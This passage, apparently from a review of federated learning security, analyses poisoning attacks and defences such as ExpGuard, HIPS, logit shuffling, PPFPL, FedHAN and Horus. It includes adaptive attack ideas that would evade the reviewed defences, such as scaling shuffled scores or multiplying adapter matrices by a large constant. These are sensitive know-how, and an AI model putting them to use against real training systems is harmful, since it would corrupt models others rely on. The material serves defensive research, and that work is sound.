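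These figures show what a well-informed attacker could do. The malicious clients saw every honest client's predictions before sending their own, and Roux and colleagues concede that using a pretrained model to compute similarities is unrealistic. They suggest that attackers could instead use the server's model from an earlier round, or their own knowledge of which classes look alike. The class prior attack needs only the honest clients' top class, which a malicious client can usually guess by running its own model.

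### Keeping a record of each client

Cronus and the geometric median judge each public image separately. This wastes information, because a client that attacks on one image probably attacks on the others too, and did so in earlier rounds. Roux and colleagues' defence, ExpGuard, gives each client a weight that depends on its whole record. In each round $t$, the server computes an outlier score $\sigma_i$ for client $i$ from its predictions on the entire public dataset, and updates the client's weight $p_i$:

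$$p_i^{t+1} = p_i^t\, e^{-\sigma_i}$$

It then uses these weights to average the predictions for every image. If an honest client scores 1 in each round and an attacker scores 2, the honest client has 2.7 times the attacker's weight after one round and 20 times after three.

The best version takes its scores from the distances that Cronus's filter computes for each image. On a single image, an honest client with an odd prediction can still score worse than the attackers. Over the 90,000 public images used for CINIC-10, the odd predictions largely average out, but the attackers' excess distance remains.

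The table gives accuracy on CINIC-10 in per cent, again with nine malicious clients out of 20.

| Attack | Plain average | Geometric median | Cronus | ExpGuard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random labels | 76.9 | 79.3 | 76.6 | 78.8 |
| Loss maximisation | 54.6 | 75.0 | 71.1 | 77.4 |
| Class prior | 45.9 | 71.2 | 65.9 | 79.2 |

ExpGuard almost cancels the class prior attack, the most damaging of the three when the server uses a plain average. Scoring and averaging took only 3.2 seconds per round on CIFAR-100 and less than a second on two other datasets.

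A defence that carries client weights from one round to the next can also end up favouring attackers. When Roux and colleagues combined ExpGuard with Cronus's complete filter, accuracy on CIFAR-10 under the class prior attack was 2.3 per cent, compared with 74.5 per cent for Cronus without ExpGuard. The version in the table, which uses only the distances, had 85.5 per cent on the same test. Guessing would give 10 per cent, so the much lower score suggests that the server had learned the attackers' rule. The filter probably sometimes kept the attackers and removed honest clients, who then lost weight and had even less influence in the next round. This result contradicts the paper's statement that ExpGuard improves every aggregation rule.

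ExpGuard also assumes that clients keep the same identity throughout training. In an open federation, an attacker with a bad record might be able to leave and rejoin under a new name.

### Copying honest mistakes

Attackers can avoid a bad record by never sending anything unusual. Hiding in Plain Sight (HIPS), a method from Roux and colleagues, restricts the attackers to the honest clients' predictions and weighted averages of them. For both the loss maximisation and the class prior attack, the most damaging choice within this range is always a single honest client's prediction. The attackers therefore find the honest client that made the worst mistake on an image, and all of them copy its prediction.

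Suppose ten honest clients give a picture a probability of 0.8 for "cat" and 0.1 for "ship", and an eleventh honest client mistakenly gives 0.3 and 0.6. The average for "cat" is about 0.75. If nine attackers copy the eleventh client, its prediction makes up ten of the 20 being averaged, so the average drops to 0.55 for "cat" and rises to 0.35 for "ship". The label is still correct but much less certain. Where honest clients are less sure, the same attack can change the top class.

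On CIFAR-100, the federation's accuracy was 66.8 per cent without attackers. ExpGuard kept it at 57.2 per cent under loss maximisation and 62.1 per cent under the class prior attack. With HIPS, the two attacks reduced accuracy to 49.3 and 46.4 per cent respectively. HIPS did much less damage on the ten-class datasets, where ExpGuard kept accuracy at about 73 per cent on CINIC-10 and 83 to 84 per cent on CIFAR-10.

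The difference may be partly because honest clients disagree more when each must learn 100 classes from a twentieth of the data, so the attackers have worse mistakes to copy. The CIFAR-100 test was also artificial, because it used the clients' private images as the public ones for lack of a suitable public dataset.

If HIPS exploits disagreement between clients, different architectures could make it stronger. Ten clients with ten different networks would probably make more varied mistakes than ten with the same network, and the attackers need only one bad prediction per image. Roux and colleagues gave all clients the same architecture and evenly divided data, so their results don't show whether different architectures strengthen the attack.

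HIPS also has drawbacks for the attacker. It does less harm than the undisguised attacks against a plain average, and Roux and colleagues found that the plain average resisted HIPS slightly better than ExpGuard did. They still argue that a server should use ExpGuard, because nobody knows in advance which attack will come and ExpGuard's worst case is better. A server that looked for duplicates would also easily spot nine clients sending identical predictions on every image, though the attackers could add a little noise to each copy.

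### Shuffling raw scores

All of these attackers were limited to probabilities, but FedMD's clients exchange raw scores (also called logits), which have no upper limit. Yu, Zhu and Hu (2024) exploit this in *Logit Poisoning Attack in Distillation-based Federated Learning and its Countermeasures*. Their attack rearranges each list of scores and then enlarges the scores. Their attackers know less than those of Roux and colleagues. They see the public dataset and know how the server combines scores, but they do not see what honest clients send.

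The attackers first train a classifier on the public dataset and average its scores for the images of each class. For images of a handwritten 9, for example, both "9" and "7" have high scores because the digits look alike. Distillation passes on these similarities between classes as well as the top answer, and Yu and colleagues want to destroy both.

If an attacker reverses the sign of every score, a client that learns from the false scores still learns which classes are alike. In Yu and colleagues' example, a model gives four classes A, B, C and D the scores 0.9, 0.8, −0.9 and −0.8. After a change of sign, A is still close to B and C to D. Swapping the scores of A and C instead gives −0.9, 0.8, 0.9 and −0.8, so the least likely class gets the highest score and B seems to resemble C rather than A.

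To find a good rearrangement for longer lists, the attackers sort each class's average scores into high, middle and low groups. They then make 500 random swaps between groups and keep those that increase the total entropy, which for one group is

$$E = -\sum_i p_i \log_2 p_i$$

where $p_i$ is the share of the group's current members that came from original group $i$. A group of three scores has an entropy of 0 if all three started in the same group, and 1.58 if each came from a different one. Finally, the attackers make sure that the highest score ends up where the lowest one was. They record the result as a fixed table for each class and use it on every public image of that class.

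The malicious clients then multiply the shuffled scores by a factor $\eta$ greater than 1. If three clients in ten are malicious and the server takes a plain average, a factor of 3 gives their scores a combined weight of nine, compared with seven for the honest clients. A minority can therefore outweigh the majority without sending anything as obvious as an enormous vector.

Yu and colleagues tested the attack on MNIST with three systems and ten rounds of communication. They divided 65,000 images evenly among the clients, used another 4,000 as the public dataset, and gave all clients the same small convolutional network. With 30 per cent of clients malicious, accuracy fell substantially in FedMD and DS-FL, but less in FedDF. In each system, the attack did more harm than flipping labels or sending a large vector limited to the same range of values.

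DS-FL withstood the attack when 10 or 20 per cent of clients were malicious. Its server sharpens the averaged predictions, which shifts probability toward the leading class. This presumably removes the attackers' influence while the correct class leads, but increases it once a wrong class leads. The FedDF result is harder to interpret because, in the version Yu and colleagues describe, clients send parameters and the server computes the scores itself. It is therefore unclear how a malicious client would send shuffled scores.

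Their countermeasure groups clients by their average scores for each class and assumes that the largest group is honest. It then measures the cosine similarity $s$ between each client's average scores and those of the honest group, and gives the client a weight proportional to $e^{s/T}$. The temperature $T$ controls how sharply the weight falls as similarity decreases. When 30 per cent of clients were attackers, this brought the accuracy of all three systems close to its level without an attack.

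An adaptive attack might still succeed by scaling up the malicious client's scores. Cosine similarity depends only on the direction of a list of scores, and the weights never reach zero. With $T = 0.5$, a client whose scores point in exactly the opposite direction to the honest ones still has $e^{-4}$, or about 1/55, of an honest client's weight. It could recover its full influence by making its scores 55 times larger. Yu and colleagues did not test the defence against larger factors chosen to offset the reduced weight. A server could prevent this attack by converting the scores to probabilities before averaging.

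### Letting clients choose whom to learn from

The defences described so far run on a server that sees each client's predictions and tries to find the honest majority. *SVAFD* instead has the clients choose which predictions to trust. Its main purpose is privacy, since predictions reveal something about a client's private data, particularly which classes it holds. Clients therefore split their predictions into coded pieces that the server can decode only after other clients have combined them. This also prevents the server from filtering individual predictions, because it can't read them.

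Each client instead computes its average raw scores for every class on its own training images and shares them in compressed form. It compares the other clients' averages with its own, again by cosine similarity, and learns only from the most similar clients, which it reselects each round. Two clients in the same federation can therefore learn from different sets of clients.

The experiments in *SVAFD* come closer than most to a federation with different models. The 100 clients used ResNets of three sizes (76,200, 171,200 or 266,100 parameters) and had moderately skewed data. The paper added its protocol to FedMD, DS-FL and two other distillation systems and ran eight poisoning attacks, which corrupted the clients' data, models or raw scores. Between 40 and 60 per cent of the clients were malicious.

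On SVHN, a set of photographed house numbers, *SVAFD* reports average accuracy gains of 3.1 to 29.2 per cent from the protocol. The largest individual gains came when 60 per cent of clients were malicious, including one of 61.1 per cent under a label-flipping attack. The paper also reports a success rate for each attack, not just backdoors, but does not define it precisely. With 60 per cent of clients malicious, this rate fell below 20 per cent during training for most attacks on SVHN. On Fashion-MNIST, a set of small clothing images, it fell below 10 per cent within 20 rounds in FedMD and DS-FL.

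A rule that trusts the majority can't be expected to work when 60 per cent of clients are malicious. Clients that choose their own teachers can compare the others with their own model, which they know is honest, so they don't need an honest majority, only enough honest clients that resemble them.

However, the protocol requires malicious clients to report their class averages truthfully. Attackers who had corrupted their own training data could instead report false averages that looked honest. A client could also train an honest model, report its true averages, and then send shuffled scores for the public images, which would apparently pass the filter.

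*SVAFD* does not compare its mix of three model sizes with a federation of identical networks, so we cannot tell whether the mix helped. The filter might even work against diversity. In the study's measurements, clients' scores closely reflect their training data, so a client that picks the most similar teachers will tend to pick those with similar data and learn less about the classes it rarely sees.

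### False prototypes

In a federation that shares prototypes, a malicious client can send false ones by training on corrupted data or by making up the numbers. Prototype values have no natural upper limit, and an attacker can control a plain average of them as easily as an average of parameters. However, the other clients only train their own features to resemble the averaged prototypes and do not copy them into their networks.

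Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *PPFPL*, propose a defence for such systems. Client $m$ in their system minimises

$$\mathcal L_m = \mathcal L_S + \frac{\lambda}{K} \sum_{k=1}^{K} \big(1 - \cos(c_m^k, C^k)\big)$$

where $\mathcal L_S$ is the ordinary classification error on its own data, $c_m^k$ is its prototype for class $k$, $C^k$ is the global prototype, $K$ is the number of classes, and $\lambda$ sets how much the client cares about agreement with the others.

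A cosine lies between −1 and 1, so the second term lies between 0 and $2\lambda$. False global prototypes can therefore raise a client's loss by at most $2\lambda$ when they arrive, however many clients are malicious. Zhang and colleagues use this bound in their proof that training converges, but it still allows a large increase. With their default $\lambda$ of 1, the loss can rise by up to 2, while a model that guesses among ten classes has a cross-entropy of only 2.3.

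PPFPL also filters the prototypes, using two servers that work on them in encrypted form. The clients' privacy depends on the two servers not colluding. Every client must scale its prototypes to length 1, which the servers can check, so no client gains influence by sending long vectors. For each class, the servers take the plain average as a reference and compare every client's prototype with it. They ignore prototypes whose cosine similarity with the reference is below a threshold and weight the rest by that similarity.

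For example, suppose prototypes have two numbers and four honest clients all send (1, 0). If an attacker sends (−0.6, 0.8), the cosine between its prototype and the average is about −0.4, so a threshold of 0 removes it. If the attacker sends (0.1, 0.995) instead, the cosine is 0.33 and the prototype stays. Because its weight is reduced, it turns the global prototype by only about 5 degrees, compared with 14 degrees in a plain average.

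The threshold of 0 that Zhang and colleagues used in their main tests may not remove much in practice. They used ResNet18 for CIFAR-10, and in a standard ResNet18 the features before the final layer are never negative. If the prototypes are averages of those features, the cosine similarity between any two of them can't be negative, so only clients that fabricate their prototypes would fall below the threshold.

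The experiments had 20 clients, each with data from only a few of the ten classes. Malicious clients either replaced the features of all their training examples with random ones or gave every example a wrong label, and then trained as usual. Zhang and colleagues compared PPFPL with Krum, FoolsGold, PBFL and ShieldFL, which are defences for shared parameters. The table gives the honest clients' average accuracy in per cent when four malicious clients randomised their features and each client had about three classes.

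| System | MNIST | Fashion-MNIST | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Krum | 96.0 | 84.2 | 62.9 |
| FoolsGold | 96.7 | 84.9 | 60.9 |
| PBFL | 97.8 | 87.0 | 38.1 |
| ShieldFL | 96.9 | 87.0 | 61.6 |
| PPFPL | 97.9 | 91.4 | 83.4 |

With six malicious clients, PPFPL's accuracy fell by less than half a point on MNIST and Fashion-MNIST.

Much of PPFPL's 20-point lead on CIFAR-10 comes from coping with skewed data rather than from resisting poisoning. When Zhang and colleagues ran FedAvg without any attackers, it still did worse than PPFPL did under attack. Sharing parameters works badly when each client has only three of the ten classes, and prototype systems avoid this problem because every client keeps a model fitted to its own classes. Comparing PPFPL with and without attackers is a better measure of its security, and the attacks reduced its accuracy only slightly.

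The filter isn't the main reason accuracy held up either. Accuracy fell only slightly when Zhang and colleagues switched off both the scaling and the filter. It also stayed high when 60 or even 80 per cent of clients were malicious, although the reference average must then have been mostly false. They explain that honest clients rely heavily on their own training data and that false prototypes affect only part of their training.

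If false prototypes have little effect, though, true ones may not help much either. The comparison doesn't include clients that train alone, so we cannot tell how much honest clients gained by joining the federation and accepting the remaining risk. Each client in these tests also had only a few classes to recognise, which makes it easier to manage without help from other clients.

The malicious clients in these tests computed their prototypes correctly but from bad data, which mostly produces noise. An attacker could instead design its prototypes, for example by submitting a copy of the global prototype for "cat" as its prototype for "dog", so that other clients learn to confuse the two. The tests also used only one architecture per dataset, so, as with Cronus, differences between architectures can't explain PPFPL's robustness.

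### The public dataset as a common point of failure

In most distillation systems, clients with completely different networks all train on the same public dataset, so an attacker who can change that dataset does not need to control a client. *Unveiling Backdoor Risks Brought by Foundation Models in Heterogeneous Federated Learning* (2023) describes such an attack on FedMD, for federations that lack suitable public data and generate it with a foundation model (a large general-purpose model). The attacker compromises the foundation model so that it generates examples that contain a trigger and carry the attacker's chosen label.

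FedMD's clients start by training on the labelled public data, so each client learns the backdoor directly, whatever its architecture. A small convolutional network and a large transformer may need different parameters to connect a sticker on a stop sign with "speed limit", but both train on the same examples. Differences between local models offer little protection here because the attacker doesn't need the backdoor to transfer from one model to another.

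Sharing predictions then preserves the backdoor. Suppose ten clients have all learned it, and each gives the attacker's label a probability of about 0.95 on a public image that contains the trigger. The average is also about 0.95, and every client trains towards that average again in the next round.

Robust aggregation doesn't help, because it works by limiting the influence of clients that disagree with the others. Here all clients are honest and agree, so the median of their predictions is the attacker's label and Cronus has no outlier to remove. ExpGuard would lower the weight of any client that had failed to learn the backdoor. FedGEMS may be the most exposed, because it relies more on the labels in its public data than on the clients' predictions.

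Unlabeled public data, as in Cronus, is safer against this attack. If a stop sign with a sticker appears in the dataset without a label, honest clients will mostly predict "stop sign", and distillation will train all the models to ignore the sticker. An attacker would have to find images that most of the clients' models misclassify in the same way. Adversarial examples built on several architectures might work, but finding such images is the one step where different local models could make the attack harder.

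The public dataset also helps attackers who leave it unchanged. Yu and colleagues' attackers trained their classifier on it to work out how to shuffle the scores, and the class prior attack uses it to measure how similar the classes are. Systems that share prototypes avoid both problems because they have no public dataset, though their clients must agree on the length of their feature vectors. A federation that keeps the public dataset has to check the dataset's source at least as carefully as it checks its members.

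## Poisoning when clients train different parts of one network

In submodel training, clients share parameters, so a malicious client can directly change other clients' models. Differences in model size also create a new weakness. Only some clients train the parameters outside the common core, so a few attackers can outnumber the honest clients there, even if they are a small minority of the whole federation.

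### Cutting up a network and putting it back together

HeteroFL, a system by Diao and colleagues, sets the width of each client's network based on what the client reports about its device. In a layer with eight input and eight output channels, for example, a half-width client gets the top-left 4 × 4 entries of the 8 × 8 parameter matrix, and a quarter-width client gets the top-left 2 × 2. The server cuts the other layers so that each layer's outputs match the next layer's inputs, and the slice works as a network on its own.

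The server puts the trained slices back in their original positions and averages each parameter over the clients that hold it. Mohammadi Ruzbahani, Yazdinejad and Karimipour (2026), in *FedReason*, write the rule for parameter $j$ as

$$G_j^{t+1} = \frac{\sum_i c_i\, M_{ij}\, W_{ij}}{\sum_i c_i\, M_{ij}}$$

where $W_{ij}$ is the value that client $i$ sends, and $M_{ij}$ is 1 if the client holds the parameter and 0 if it doesn't. The weight $c_i$ is the same for every client in HeteroFL. A parameter that nobody holds keeps its old value.

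Suppose a federation has 14 half-width clients and 6 full-width ones. All 20 train the inner quarter of a typical layer, but only the six full-width clients train the outer three quarters. If those six send values that average 1.0 for an outer parameter, averaging over only them sets it to 1.0. Counting the other 14 clients as zeros would give 0.3, and *Breaking the Capacity Bottleneck in Model-Heterogeneous Federated Learning via Gradual Model Restoration* (2025) gives this dilution as the reason to leave them out. In *FedPLT* (2026), clients train selected parts of each layer. It also averages over only the clients that trained a part, but weights them by the size of their datasets.

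The same rule gives an attacker more influence over parameters outside the core, where a single client has a sixth of the weight, compared with a twentieth in the core. Under *FedPLT*'s version, the attacker could gain still more influence by exaggerating how much data it has.

### Four attackers among six clients

Robust aggregation can replace the average, but it needs an honest majority among the clients that hold each parameter. In a hypothetical example, 4 of the 20 clients are malicious, which is well within what the median can withstand. If all four claim to have large devices, they make up four of the six clients that hold the outer parameters. If the two honest clients then send 1.0 and 1.1 for some parameter and the attackers all send −5, the median is −5.

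Krum does no better. It needs at least 11 clients to withstand four attackers, so six are too few, though 20 would be enough. Any other rule that follows the majority will also follow the attackers. Three attackers, only 15 per cent of the federation, would be enough to outnumber the two honest clients.

The attack works because clients choose their own size. If the server picked the six full-width clients at random, the chance of all four attackers being among them would be about 0.3 per cent. Checking clients' claims might not help, since an attacker can rent a powerful computer and report it truthfully. The server could instead refuse to update any parameter held by fewer than nine clients, the minimum for an honest majority against four attackers. In this example, that would leave three quarters of the full-width network untrained.

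The damage would also be uneven, falling mainly on the full-width models, including the one on the server, which is often the federation's most valuable product. The 14 half-width models contain none of the outer parameters, so false values there cannot affect them directly. They could still be harmed indirectly, because the two honest full-width clients train the core together with the poisoned region and send back the resulting updates.

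Attackers who control only part of a network may still be able to plant a backdoor. *Backdoor Federated Learning by Poisoning Backdoor-Critical Layers* (Zhuang, Yu and colleagues, 2023) found that attacking a small subset of layers can work as well as attacking the whole model. The attack succeeded against seven defences when 10 per cent of clients were malicious. It targeted whole layers, whereas HeteroFL's outer region contains part of almost every layer. Attackers could still, in principle, use the outer channels to detect a trigger and raise the score of their chosen class, but only full-width models would contain the backdoor.

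No published work seems to test a poisoning attack on HeteroFL or a similar system in which attackers lie about their device size. *Breaking Privacy in Model-Heterogeneous Federated Learning* (2024) attacks federations with unequal client models, but to learn about private data rather than to poison the model. The closest parallel is *Delayed Momentum Aggregation* (2025), which studies federations that use only some of their clients in each round. It points out that attackers can then form a majority in some rounds, and that most robust methods fail when this happens. Its remedy is to include the last message from every client that the server did not pick. This would not protect HeteroFL's outer parameters, because half-width clients have never sent values for them.

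### Slices that the server chooses

A server can assign slices itself instead of letting clients choose. Németh and colleagues describe several ways to do this, including one that randomly divides clients into four groups and gives each group a different corner of the matrix. Attackers then can't all choose the same region, though they may be assigned to it by chance. If four of 20 clients are attackers and five random clients hold a given parameter, the chance that attackers have a majority among those five is about 3 per cent. Redrawing the slices every round would spread these local majorities over the whole network instead of letting them build up in one place.

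Sharing fewer parameters can also weaken an attack. *Communication-Efficient Byzantine-Robust Federated Conformal Prediction via Partial Sharing* (2026) shows this for a linear model with $D$ parameters, of which each client sends only $M$. The expected energy (the sum of the squared changes) that a Byzantine client's false message contributes falls to $M/D$ of its value under full sharing.

HeteroFL's averaging rule would reverse this result because it divides by only the clients that hold a parameter, which prevents the dilution that protected the model. Suppose 20 clients each send a quarter of the parameters, so that five clients hold each one, and an attacker shifts every value it sends by 1. If the server divides by 20, each of those parameters moves by 0.05, and the attack has a quarter of the energy it would have under full sharing. If the server divides by five, each moves by 0.2.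 This is four times the shift on a quarter as many parameters, so the attack has four times the energy it would have under full sharing.

### Comparing updates of different sizes and ages

Many defences look for clients whose updates are far from the others. This is less reliable when updates differ in size, because the same deviation per parameter adds up to a larger distance in an update with more parameters. If honest full-width updates are 10 from the average, honest half-width updates are about 5 from it, because they have a quarter of the parameters. A server that accepts distances up to 12 would let a half-width attacker deviate about 2.4 times as much per parameter as an honest client.

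Comparing update directions instead of distances has a similar problem. Suppose a full-width and a half-width client agree exactly on all the parameters they share, and every change is equally large. If the server fills the gaps in the smaller update with zeros, the cosine similarity is only 0.5, and it falls to 0.25 if the smaller client is quarter-width.

Late updates can also make honest clients look malicious. A client might receive a parameter at 1.0, train it to 1.2 and return it after the shared value has reached 2.0. Clients that started from 2.0 send 2.2. All of them changed the parameter by 0.2, but the late value looks false. Comparing changes instead of values solves this example, but in general the right change also depends on how far training has progressed. *PoiSAFL* exploits the differences between honest models in federations whose servers combine the fastest clients' models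 without waiting for the rest. Its malicious models are hard to distinguish from the honest ones, and they get past three common kinds of defence.

Mohammadi Ruzbahani and colleagues recorded such mistakes in a federation with no attackers. Every ten rounds, their server uses a large language model, Claude Opus 5.5, to inspect the clients' parameters and write the program that combines them. Three of the ten clients trained a full-width network, three a half-width one and four a quarter-width one. In a run on CIFAR-100, the program compared the directions of the updates and reduced the weights of the three full-width clients to about 0.02. The language model detected the error at round 11 and replaced the rule.

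Another mistake went undetected in a run on CIFAR-10. Two clients with half-width models had no images of one class, so honest training lowered their models' scores for that class. The language model wrongly classified this as label flipping and excluded the clients in 36 of the last 40 rounds. The missing data caused the mistake, but the difference in width hid the harm because the server checked only the full-width model. The half-width model's accuracy was 58.5 and 63.4 per cent at two checkpoints when the clients were included, and between 52.5 and 53.8 per cent at three checkpoints when they were excluded.

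In 12 runs with skewed data, equal widths and no attackers, the same system never reduced a client's weight to zero. Unequal widths may have contributed to the exclusion, though a single run is weak evidence. The study's poisoning tests all used equal widths, so they don't show how well the system finds attackers among clients with unequal widths.

### FedHAN

Wang, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *FedHAN*, try to make updates comparable before measuring how far apart they are. Their server keeps each client's latest update. When a client sends a new slice, the server fills in the missing parameters from that client's earlier updates. It also builds a reference for each client from the shared model's updates, matching the rounds that the client's values came from. The suspicion score is the distance between the two:

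$$s_i = \lVert \check g_i - \bar g_i \rVert_2$$

where $\bar g_i$ is the client's completed update and $\check g_i$ is its reference. The server thus compares a late client with the shared model as it was when that client started training.

The server then applies DBSCAN, a method that finds dense groups of points and marks isolated ones as noise, to the scores. If all the scores form one group, the server removes no clients. Otherwise, it splits the scores into two clusters and removes the clients in the cluster with the higher average. For example, if the scores are 1.0, 1.1, 1.2, 4.0 and 4.3, it removes the last two clients.

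Wang and colleagues prove that honest clients have lower expected scores than attackers who reverse the sign of their updates. The proof does not cover subtler attacks. FedHAN also relies on clients to report their own width. If attackers outnumber honest clients in the outer region, they largely determine the shared update there, so the reference would resemble their messages more than the honest ones.

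Attackers may have done damage before the server finds them, so FedHAN also repairs the model. It goes back $m$ rounds and repeats the training without the malicious clients. To save communication, it asks honest clients for new updates only in the early rounds and at fixed intervals, and estimates the rest:

$$\hat g_i = \bar g_i + H_i(\hat w - w)$$

Here $w$ is the old model, $\hat w$ is the repaired one, and $H_i$ estimates how the client's update changes as the model changes. Suppose a client sent an update of 0.5 when a parameter was 2.0, and the update grows by 0.3 for each unit the parameter grows. If the repaired value is 1.6, the estimated update is 0.5 − 0.3 × 0.4, or 0.38. With 50 clients, 20 updates per round and ten rounds to repeat, the server has to store about 400 times the size of the network for this method.

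To test detection, Wang and colleagues used 50 clients, ten of them malicious. The attackers flipped labels, planted backdoors, and used the trim attack, in which they designed false updates to defeat robust aggregation. The table gives the percentage of clients that each method classified correctly. FoolsGold looks for clients with suspiciously similar updates, and FLDetector looks for clients whose updates are inconsistent from round to round.

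| Data | Attack | FoolsGold | FLDetector | FedHAN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | Trim | 92 | 96 | 100 |
| MNIST | Backdoor | 83 | 84 | 91 |
| MNIST | Label flipping | 79 | 81 | 90 |
| Fashion-MNIST | Trim | 91 | 95 | 100 |
| Fashion-MNIST | Backdoor | 77 | 80 | 90 |
| Fashion-MNIST | Label flipping | 72 | 81 | 87 |
| CIFAR-10 | Trim | 93 | 95 | 100 |
| CIFAR-10 | Backdoor | 63 | 75 | 87 |
| CIFAR-10 | Label flipping | 65 | 75 | 82 |

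FedHAN did best in every test, beating the better of the other two methods by 4 to 12 points. The 12 per cent gain in the paper's abstract is the largest of these differences. Since a fifth of the clients were malicious, a detector that labelled every client honest would be right about 80 per cent of the time. FedHAN did only slightly better than this against label flipping on CIFAR-10, and FLDetector did worse.

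The paper's error rates are less reliable. Its table gives FLDetector a false-positive rate of 78 per cent for backdoors on CIFAR-10, but the method couldn't have flagged 78 per cent of honest clients and still classified 75 per cent of all clients correctly. The text reverses the table's false-positive and false-negative labels, which fits the CIFAR-10 results better. For label flipping on CIFAR-10, FedHAN therefore probably missed 31 per cent of attackers and flagged 14 per cent of honest clients.

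Wang and colleagues also compared FedHAN's accuracy with that of two other systems that accept late updates, apparently in tests without attackers. FedHAN beat the better one, TWAFL, by 2.8 to 9.5 points, or 5.3 on average, but the abstract gives the gain as 7.86 per cent and the discussion as 9.56 per cent. The abstract also reports that FedHAN's repaired models were 7.26 per cent more accurate than those produced by other recovery methods, including retraining without the attackers. After recovery, the backdoor attack succeeded about 12.7 per cent of the time.

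The clients' models in the detection tests differed little in size. Wang and colleagues drew their widths from a bell curve with a mean of 0.5 and a standard deviation of 0.05, then rounded them to one of four sizes. About half the clients would therefore have trained 50 per cent of the network's parameters and the rest 75 per cent. With so many clients at each size, ten attackers could hardly form a local majority. Wang and colleagues also ran no test with equal sizes, so the results don't show whether the size differences made attackers easier or harder to find.

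### Horus and low-rank adapters

Clients with different architectures can also share small additions to their networks and keep the rest private. Horus, the system in *Heterogeneity-Oblivious Robust Federated Learning*, does this with low-rank adaptation (LoRA), a method for adjusting a large network cheaply. LoRA leaves a layer's original parameters $W$ fixed and adds the product of two thin matrices:

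$$W' = W + BA$$

Matrix $A$ reduces the layer's input to a few numbers, and $B$ expands them to the size of the layer's output. For a layer with 512 inputs and 512 outputs, $W$ has 262,144 parameters. Horus reduces the input to eight numbers, so $A$ and $B$ have 4,096 parameters each, and together about 3 per cent as many as $W$.

According to the Horus paper, different architectures make defence harder because clients' updates are hard to compare. In Horus, clients share only their adapters, which is meant to reduce both the differences between honest clients and the number of parameters that attackers can change.

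The designers examined the singular values of $A$ and $B$ to find out which part of the adapters to trust. These values measure how strongly a matrix acts in each of its main directions. The designers calculated the five largest values' share of the total. If the eight values are 10, 5, 2, 1, 1, 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, this share is 95 per cent; if they are all equal, it is 62.5 per cent. In the example they show, the share for $A$ in the final layer stayed above 90 per cent, and it was always lower for two poisoned clients than for an honest one. The share for $B$ fluctuated for honest and poisoned clients alike. They report the same pattern for other datasets, architectures and attacks.

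The filter therefore looks only at $A$. It combines the share $R$ of the five largest singular values with their entropy $H$, which is high when the values are nearly equal:

$$S_i = \lambda\,\big|(1-R_i) - \mu_R\big| + (1-\lambda)\left|\frac{H_i - \mu_H}{\sigma_H}\right|$$

Here $\mu_R$ is the clients' average of $1 - R$, $\mu_H$ and $\sigma_H$ are the mean and standard deviation of their entropies, and $\lambda$ sets the balance between the two terms. A client scores high if its singular values are unusually concentrated or unusually even. The server removes clients that score above the 95th percentile and, among the remaining clients, gives more weight to those whose main directions agree with the previous global adapter.

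The tests had ten clients, some with a convolutional network and some with a recurrent one, which reads an image as a sequence. Two clients were malicious in each round. Across three datasets, six attacks and three levels of data skew, Horus had the highest accuracy in 49 of 54 combinations. Its average lead over the next best method was 2.7 percentage points on CIFAR-10 and 3.3 on CIFAR-100. Accuracy on CIFAR-10 was still modest, between 34 and 57 per cent.

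The comparison favours Horus, because the other defences had to combine full models from both architectures, padded with zeros to the same shape. Much of the benefit may come from sharing less of the model. In a test with the Fang attack on CIFAR-10, sharing only the first and last layers raised accuracy by 12.9 points over sharing every layer, even without LoRA. Accuracy was also higher when the server filtered by $A$ (48.4 per cent) than by $B$ (37.6 per cent). The paper assumes that diversity hinders defence, but its experiments did not include a federation with a single architecture.

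With ten clients, only the highest score can lie above the 95th percentile, so the filter removes at most one client per round and always misses at least one of the two attackers. When nobody attacks, it removes an honest client.

Horus also has HeteroFL's problem with outer parameters. Each adapter's dimensions depend on its layer, so the server pads the adapters to a common size and averages each entry over only the clients that hold it. If few honest clients have a wide layer, attackers can outnumber them in the outer entries.

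An adaptive attack could be even simpler, because the filter's score doesn't change if a client multiplies $A$ by a constant, and the weighting ignores both the length and the sign of a client's main direction. A malicious client could therefore train honestly, multiply $A$ by −1,000 and keep the same score and weight. The server would include the enlarged matrix in its average. None of the six tested attacks simply enlarges an honest update this way. Limiting the length of each matrix before averaging would prevent it.

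## Whether personal parameters keep backdoors out

Once a malicious client has trained a backdoor into its copy of the shared model, the server's averaging passes it on to every other client. In personalised federated learning, each client adapts the shared model before using it. Further training on clean local data might overwrite the backdoor, and keeping some layers private might block it, because the client never accepts the server's version of those layers. Private layers have blocked backdoors more effectively than further training in most tests, but newer attacks get past both.

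### How strongly Ditto follows the shared model

Ditto, which Tian Li and colleagues introduced in 2021 as a way to make federated learning fairer and more robust, relies on local training. Each client keeps two complete models. It trains one jointly with the others, as in FedAvg, and the other for its own use, with a penalty for moving away from the shared one. Client $k$ chooses its personal parameters $v_k$ to minimise

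$$F_k(v_k) + \frac{\lambda}{2}\,\lVert v_k - w^* \rVert^2$$

where $F_k$ is the error on its own data and $w^*$ are the shared parameters. If $\lambda$ is zero, the client trains alone, and neither backdoors nor useful knowledge can reach it. As $\lambda$ grows, the personal model approaches the shared one, including any backdoor.

Between these extremes, the result depends on how much the client's data constrain each parameter. Suppose that a value of 1 fits the client's data best, and that moving a parameter to $v$ raises the error by $\frac{h}{2}(v-1)^2$. If an attacker has moved the shared value to $w$, the client settles at

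$$v = \frac{h + \lambda w}{h + \lambda}$$

With $w = 5$ and $\lambda = 0.1$, the client ends up at 1.36 if $h$ is 1, and the attack has little effect. If $h$ is 0.01, the client ends up at 4.64, close to what the attacker wanted. A well-made backdoor probably depends on parameters with a small $h$, because it must leave the model's answers on clean images unchanged.

The client could reduce $\lambda$ to 0.001, which brings the value back to 1.36 even when $h$ is 0.01. But it would also lose much of what the shared model has learned about cases that are rare in its own data, such as a class with only three images. A client with little data has many such cases, so it needs a large $\lambda$ and is the most exposed to a backdoor.

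### Six methods under the same attacks

*Revisiting Personalized Federated Learning* (Qin, Yao and colleagues, 2023) compared Ditto with five other personalised methods in 600 experiments. One client was malicious, out of 100 on CIFAR-10 and 200 on FEMNIST, a set of handwritten characters in which each client has one person's writing. The malicious client joined every tenth round and could change only its own data. In separate tests, it tried to plant a backdoor using a small grid in the corner of the image, a faint cartoon cat blended over the whole image, a wave pattern, or naturally unusual images, such as one airline's planes labelled as trucks.

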